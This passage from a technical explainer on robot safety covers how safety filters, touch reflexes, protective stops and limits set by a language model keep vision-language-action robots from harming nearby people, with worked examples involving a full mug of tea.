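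The planner also needs a model that predicts the motion correctly, which is much harder when the robot touches things. A drone's flight follows well-known equations, but whether a wet mug slips depends on friction that the robot can't measure in advance. The proof also assumes that the limits stay the same during the 4 seconds the judge takes. This holds for a landing field, but a person beside the arm might move in that time.

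Like other checks on text, AESOP's detector lacks precise distances. It reads a list of objects and rough locations, so "a hand on the table" could describe a hand 5 centimetres from the gripper or 50. Its warehouse test of spotting odd objects used only written scenes, with no moving arm, so it provides no evidence about avoiding contact.

Among the monitors for learned manipulation, SafeLoop comes closest to AESOP's idea of a retreat. It can send the arm back to a saved position, but nothing guarantees that the path back is still clear. Unlike AESOP's detector, SafeLoop takes the robot's proposed action into account, so it should be better suited to dangers that depend on how the arm moves.

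Unlike an arm in free space, a humanoid can fall over if it stops abruptly. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* explains that the stopping time depends on the balance controller and on where the robot is in its stride, and that nobody has certified this part of the reaction. It therefore uses the longest stopping time measured in tests and reports the resulting distance as an estimate, not a certified value. The robot's own speed also matters if it is walking toward the person. If a humanoid walks at 0.5 metres per second toward a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 4 metres during a 1.9-second delay, before the robot has begun to stop.

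## Which protections can act within milliseconds?

A robot that waits for new text from its language layer can't keep its distance from somebody walking toward it, so a faster program has to limit its motion in the meantime. A safety filter could do this. It runs between the fast module and the motors and changes each commanded motion only as much as needed to keep it within set limits. Other protections respond to touch, force or loss of balance.

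### A limit on how fast a gap may close

Many recent filters for VLAs use a control barrier function, a technique that *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes as computationally fast and minimally invasive. The function $h$ measures a safety margin, such as the gap between the gripper and a child's hand. It is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The filter requires that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

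so the margin may shrink, but never faster than $\alpha$ times its current size. Of all the commands $u$ that satisfy this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to what the fast module requested:

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{command}} \rVert^2$$

With a gap of 0.20 metres and a factor of 2 per second, the arm may approach at no more than 0.4 metres per second. If the fast module commands 0.3, the filter changes nothing. If it commands 0.6, the filter lowers the approach speed to 0.4 and leaves any sideways motion alone. At 0.10 metres the cap is 0.2 metres per second, and it keeps falling as the gap shrinks, so in theory the arm never reaches the hand.

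In practice, this depends on how often the filter rechecks the gap. At 0.4 metres per second, the arm moves 4 millimetres between checks that are 10 milliseconds apart. If the filter checked only when the example robot's fast module runs, every 0.5 seconds, the arm could cross the whole 0.20-metre gap between checks. If it checked only when the slow module runs, once a second, the arm could move 0.40 metres, twice the gap.

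The gap also shrinks if the hand moves toward the arm. If the hand approaches at 1.6 metres per second from 0.20 metres away, the condition requires the arm to retreat at 1.2 metres per second. A filter that ignores the hand's speed would still let the arm approach at 0.4 metres per second.

### A filter for the whole forearm

Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026) built a filter of this kind for $\pi_{0.5}$ in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*. It encloses the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and keeps them all away from a sixth around the hazard, because a filter that guards only the gripper can let the forearm knock over a glass. Before the task, a VLM names the hazard and a detector locates it. During the task, a program tracks small patches of the camera image and moves the hazard's ellipsoid with them.

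In simulations with one designated hazard, which moved in most of the tests, the filter reduced the share of runs in which the hazard was disturbed from 65.6 to 27.3 percent. A disturbance could be as small as a millimetre. The share of runs in which the robot touched the hazard fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. Task success hardly changed, from 62.9 percent without the filter to 61.4 percent with it.

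A physical SO-101 arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without. The sample is small and a person moved the hazard by hand, but the difference in contacts is large.

The barrier calculation took at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99 percent of runs on a laptop processor. Separately from the filter, Agarwal and Raghunathan cut the time for each call to $\pi_{0.5}$ from 343 to 177.3 milliseconds by removing an unused camera input, shortening the space reserved for text and halving the number of refinement steps.

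The filter's reaction time is much longer than 2.2 milliseconds. It runs about 20 times a second and updates the hazard's position only at every fifth step, or every 0.25 seconds. The simulated hazards moved at 5 centimetres per second, so they travelled just over a centimetre between updates. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 40 centimetres in the same time. In a separate test, moving the hazard 5 centimetres from where the filter had located it removed almost three quarters of the filter's benefit.

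Better tracking would help, but not enough. In one of the moving-hazard tests, the robot disturbed the hazard in 22.4 percent of runs with the normal tracker and in 18.4 percent when the simulator supplied the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter doesn't guard the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how each link will move. If no command satisfies all the limits, the software executes the fast module's original command, which is a poor default near people. Agarwal and Raghunathan leave safe fallback behaviour to future work and claim no guarantee for moving hazards.

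A related filter, *VLPSA* (2026), covers the robot's full body and, after a grasp, the object it holds. If the robot is holding a knife, a filter that covers only the robot's arm could keep the gripper clear of a person's forearm but let the blade hit it.

### A barrier that joins action chunks

A barrier in a VLA doesn't always serve safety. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Barrier-Constrained Guidance For Real-time Asynchronous VLA Execution*, use similar mathematics to prevent jumps between overlapping action chunks. Their method, FreeBar, measures the mismatch $E$ between a new chunk and the remaining actions of the old one. As the refinement steps turn random numbers into actions, with progress $t$ running from 0 to 1, an idealised version of the method keeps the mismatch below

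$$E(t) \le E(0)\,(1-t)^{\alpha}$$

As in real-time chunking, the match is strictest for the actions the robot carries out while the model computes. But FreeBar calculates the correction directly from the difference between the chunks, which cuts inference time by more than 45 percent.

It also seems to improve performance when inference is slow. On simulated tasks such as throwing and catching, with a delay of four control steps, the robot succeeded 49 percent of the time when it switched chunks abruptly, 61.4 percent with real-time chunking and 68.3 percent with FreeBar. On a real conveyor belt, FreeBar averaged about 75 percent across several settings, compared with 56 percent for real-time chunking.

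But FreeBar pulls the new chunk toward the old one even if the old one leads into a child's hand. Yu and colleagues explicitly do not claim the formal guarantee that a true control barrier function can give, and even a guarantee would cover only continuity, not hazards. A robot that uses FreeBar therefore still needs a safety filter that acts on the commands after FreeBar has joined the chunks.

### Moving back to a saved position

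SafeLoop predicts hazards and can move the arm back to a saved position, but it decides only about once a second, which is too slow to protect within milliseconds. Lou and colleagues also tried simply stopping the robot whenever the predictor flagged a hazard, but then it almost never finished its task.

They compared SafeLoop with a simpler remedy, in which the robot stays where it is and draws a new set of actions. The results below are for $\pi_0$ on 24 simulated tasks, with 16 runs each.

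| Method | Task success | Runs with a collision, stuck arm or uncontrolled motion | Runs with a dropped, toppled or disturbed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ alone | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% |
| New actions from the current position | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% |
| SafeLoop | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Moving back can free an arm that is wedged against something, which new actions often can't do. SafeLoop chooses the saved position with the lowest predicted risk and plans a collision-free path to it. If it finds no such path, it cancels the return. In three tasks on physical arms, with 25 runs each, SafeLoop reduced hazards by about 78 percent on average.

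A saved position counts as "safe" only because the predicted risk was below a threshold when the robot was there, which doesn't formally guarantee safety. Returning the arm to that position also doesn't undo changes to the scene, such as spilled tea. The return can itself cause a spill, because a collision-free path between two positions that hold the mug upright may still tilt it on the way.

### Touch and force

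Once the robot is touching somebody, a distance filter can do little, and force becomes the useful measurement. Figure says the fingertip sensors used with Helix 02 detect forces as small as three grams, about 0.03 newtons. Such a sensor could trigger a reflex, a fixed response that doesn't wait for a model to run.

The earlier example of an arm pressing on a hand at 0.25 metres per second shows how much this could help. Suppose a reflex starts to brake the arm 20 milliseconds after contact, at 2 metres per second squared. With the same stiffness $k$ as before, the force then peaks at

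$$F = k\left(vT + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right) = 1000\,(0.005 + 0.016) \approx 21\ \text{N}$$

instead of the 475 newtons it could reach in 1.9 seconds, though the arm must still back away afterwards.

Figure describes the touch readings as an input to the 200 Hz fast module, not to the 1,000 Hz balance controller, and doesn't state the delay between touch and motion. Fingertip sensors also can't detect a forearm pressing on someone, but a force limit in the joint controllers can restrict how hard it presses. If the software keeps the target within 2 centimetres of the measured position, this arm can't push steadily with more than 20 newtons, whatever it touches. The arm's momentum can still add to the force on impact, so the robot needs a speed limit too.

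Choosing a limit for the gripper is harder. To hold a mug of mass $m$ between two fingers, each finger has to press with at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A half-kilogram mug needs about 5 newtons from each finger if $\mu$ is 0.5, but 12 if the mug is wet and $\mu$ falls to 0.2. A limit of 10 newtons would therefore drop the wet mug, and a higher one would squeeze a trapped finger harder.

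Touch reflexes can also conflict, because the gripper should tighten when the mug slips but open when it has caught a finger. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) found that many drops are hard to anticipate because they can depend on subtle details of the contact. Its safety filter sometimes prevented a drop by halting the task. In 3 of 10 trials at one height, the robot hand kept hold of a light bulb but stopped turning it.

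### When stopping causes harm

A certified protective stop, such as the one a factory's laser scanner triggers, works independently of the VLA and the slow module, so an error in either can't delay it. It is probably the best final safeguard for an arm that isn't holding anything.

If the arm is holding tea, the same stop may cause a spill. When a mug of radius $R$ suddenly starts to brake at a steady rate $a$, the pendulum model from earlier predicts that the tea climbs the front side by up to

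$$\Delta = \frac{2Ra}{g}$$

For a radius of 4 centimetres, that is 1.6 centimetres at 2 metres per second squared and 0.8 centimetres at 1 metre per second squared. Halving the braking rate doubles the braking distance, so the arm has to move more slowly near people. With half a metre of space and a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the separation rule's speed limit falls from 1.23 to 0.90 metres per second if the person is standing still. If the person is walking toward the robot, it falls from 0.34 to 0.19 metres per second.

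A barrier filter with a small factor can brake the arm gently. An arm that follows the cap exactly decelerates at $\alpha v$, the factor times its speed. From 0.4 metres per second, a factor of 2 starts the braking 20 centimetres from a still object and needs only 0.8 metres per second squared. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter uses a factor of 10, which would start the braking at 4 centimetres and need 4 metres per second squared. But even a small factor can't make the braking gentle when a hand suddenly appears 5 centimetres away.

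A walking robot can't stop by locking its joints or cutting the power, because it would fall. In the simple rod model, a robot whose weight sits at height $H$ has to put its foot down at a distance

$$x = v\sqrt{\frac{H}{g}}$$

ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. At half a metre per second with $H = 0.9$ metres, that is 15 centimetres. The robot may therefore have to step toward the person it is trying to avoid, and the controller needs enough clear floor for that step.

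Figure trained Helix 02's 1,000 Hz balance controller on more than 1,000 hours of human motion data, in over 200,000 parallel simulated environments with widely varied conditions. The controller learned to reproduce the motions while staying upright, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure reports no fall rate and doesn't describe what happens when an emergency stop is triggered mid-stride. A certified stop for such a robot would have to cover the learned controller as well as the brakes.

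### Distances without meanings

The main objection to all these fast protections is that they work with positions and forces, while many dangers depend on what an object is. A filter that prevents collisions will let the arm carry a full cup over a laptop, because nothing is in the way.

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured this on a real arm that people steered by remote control. The study compared no filter, a filter that only prevents collisions and keeps the arm within its limits, and one that also enforces rules for the held object. The table gives the average share of time that the robot broke at least one rule that applied to the held object and the scene.

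| Held object | Objects nearby | No filter | Collision filter | Filter with object rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | books | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | books | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Cup of water | laptop, books | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Lit candle | balloons, paper towel | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Knife | balloons, paper towel | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the sponge but barely helped with the candle, so the objection is correct about filters that use only geometry. The last column supports the main reply, that a language model can set the limits before the subtask starts and a fast filter can then enforce them.

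### Limits written in advance

In Brunke and colleagues' system, GPT-4o receives a list of the objects in the scene and the name of the held object. For a cup of water near a laptop, it returns three rules. The cup must not go above the laptop, the arm should approach the laptop cautiously, and the gripper should not rotate freely. Software turns the first rule into a forbidden volume above the laptop and the second into a smaller $\alpha$. In the earlier example, reducing $\alpha$ from 2 to 0.5 would lower the speed cap from 0.4 to 0.1 metres per second. The filter then applies these limits 45 times a second without querying the language model again.

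The zeros in the table show that the filter enforced GPT-4o's rules, but they don't measure whether those rules were right. GPT-4o found 99 percent of a separate set of more than 50 correct rules when the researchers asked about one object and relationship at a time, but only 60 percent of the rules it proposed were correct. When they asked for all the rules at once, it found 78 percent, and only 29 percent of its proposals were correct. They adjusted the prompt until it did well enough on their test data, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic. Asking separate questions takes more calls, but the robot can make them before it moves, when a delay only makes the task take longer.

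An unnecessary rule usually makes the robot less useful, while a missing one can let it cause harm, so recall matters more than precision. Brunke and colleagues' filter has other gaps. Its rotation rule only penalises turning the gripper, which lowered the median rotation speed by 75 percent but doesn't guarantee that the cup stays level. They also tested it only in static scenes, with no people moving through them.

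Huang, Seita and Bıyık (2026) make the tilt limit strict in *Beyond the End-Effector*. Their arm presses a button or pushes a drawer with its elbow or forearm while its gripper holds something. GPT-5.5 converts the task description into limits, such as keeping the gripper within 25 degrees of upright. A planner then discards any arm position that exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance. With such limits, the system succeeded in 78 percent of trials, compared with 33 percent for a version of an earlier method. But the planner runs before the motion starts, so it can't respond if somebody bumps the arm.

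*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) combines limits set in advance with a fast filter for a moving robot. A language model converts an instruction such as "move slowly near the sofa" into an object, a minimum distance and a maximum speed. The filter takes 2 or 10 milliseconds on average, depending on the version. GPT-4o produced correct limits in 52 of 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight. In simulated rooms, the robot followed instructions to slow down in 93 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent with a filter that used only geometry.

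With vaguer instructions, such as "be extra careful near stairs", the robot respected the limits in every run but reached its goal in only 60 percent. Feng and colleagues warn that the system can also fail if it misses an object or loses track of its own position, and that slow perception is a problem when an obstacle suddenly appears. They tested wheeled robots in static surroundings, so their results are weak evidence for how the system would handle an arm near a moving hand.

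All three systems translate language into explicit distances, angles or speeds. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead describes a filter trained to apply a phrase such as "avoid the wine bottle" directly to camera images. In a simulated task of moving a block, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76 to 46 percent, but task success fell from 100 to 40 percent. The words had an effect, since the robot touched the forbidden object in 26 percent of one set of tests and a permitted one in 74 percent. But the collision rate is still far too high, and it was the same when the filter received the objects' exact positions.

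Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether current VLMs could recognise from an image that the robot had broken a rule. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, the best of the eleven models, detected only 56.4 percent of violations, and GPT-5.5 detected 52.8 percent. These results aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's 99 percent, but they suggest that a slow module may be better at listing what must not happen than at detecting when it does. Listing also suits a slow module because limits written before a motion starts can apply throughout it.

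### Who does what when the robot brings the tea

Suppose somebody tells the example robot, "bring me the tea, and careful, it's very full." Before the arm moves, the slow module should turn the warning into numerical limits, such as a maximum tilt, a braking limit of 1 metre per second squared and a forbidden volume above the laptop. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, naming and locating one hazard took about 1.6 seconds, a small delay if it occurs once per task. Some limits should not depend on the slow module. For example, the filter should treat every person as a hazard, because a child who enters later won't be on a list written at the start.

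| Danger | Layer that should act | Response | Limit set beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The slow module chooses a bottle of bleach | text check | blocks the subtask before the arm moves | none |
| A child's hand appears beside the mug | safety filter | slows the reach, then backs away | minimum distance from any person |
| The gripper closes on a finger | touch reflex | opens the gripper | low force until the grip is confirmed |
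| The mug starts to slip | touch-based grip control | tightens the grip | force range for a full mug |
| The forearm presses on somebody | force limit | caps the force, then moves away | maximum force |
| The route crosses the laptop | safety filter | steers around it | forbidden volume above the laptop |
| Somebody walks toward the full mug | safety filter, with a protective stop as backup | slows down gently | lower speed and braking limit |
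| Somebody bumps into a walking robot | balance controller | takes a recovery step | clear floor around the feet |
| Tea spills on somebody's clothes | slow module | tells the person to pull the cloth away | none |

Sometimes the robot can't satisfy all the limits at once. Suppose the arm is carrying the mug at 0.25 metres per second when a hand appears 5 centimetres ahead, and the protection reacts in 0.1 seconds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared stops the mug about 1 centimetre short of the hand, but the tea climbs 1.6 centimetres up the side of the mug. If the tea started only 1 centimetre below the rim, it spills hot toward the child. Braking at half that rate keeps the tea in, but the mug touches the hand at 0.11 metres per second.

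If the mug holds hot tea, a gentle touch is probably less harmful than a spill, but if it holds cold water, stopping hard and accepting the spill is better. A filter that always puts distance first would therefore make the wrong choice with the tea. The slow module has to set which limit takes priority before the arm picks up the mug, because it can't decide in a tenth of a second.
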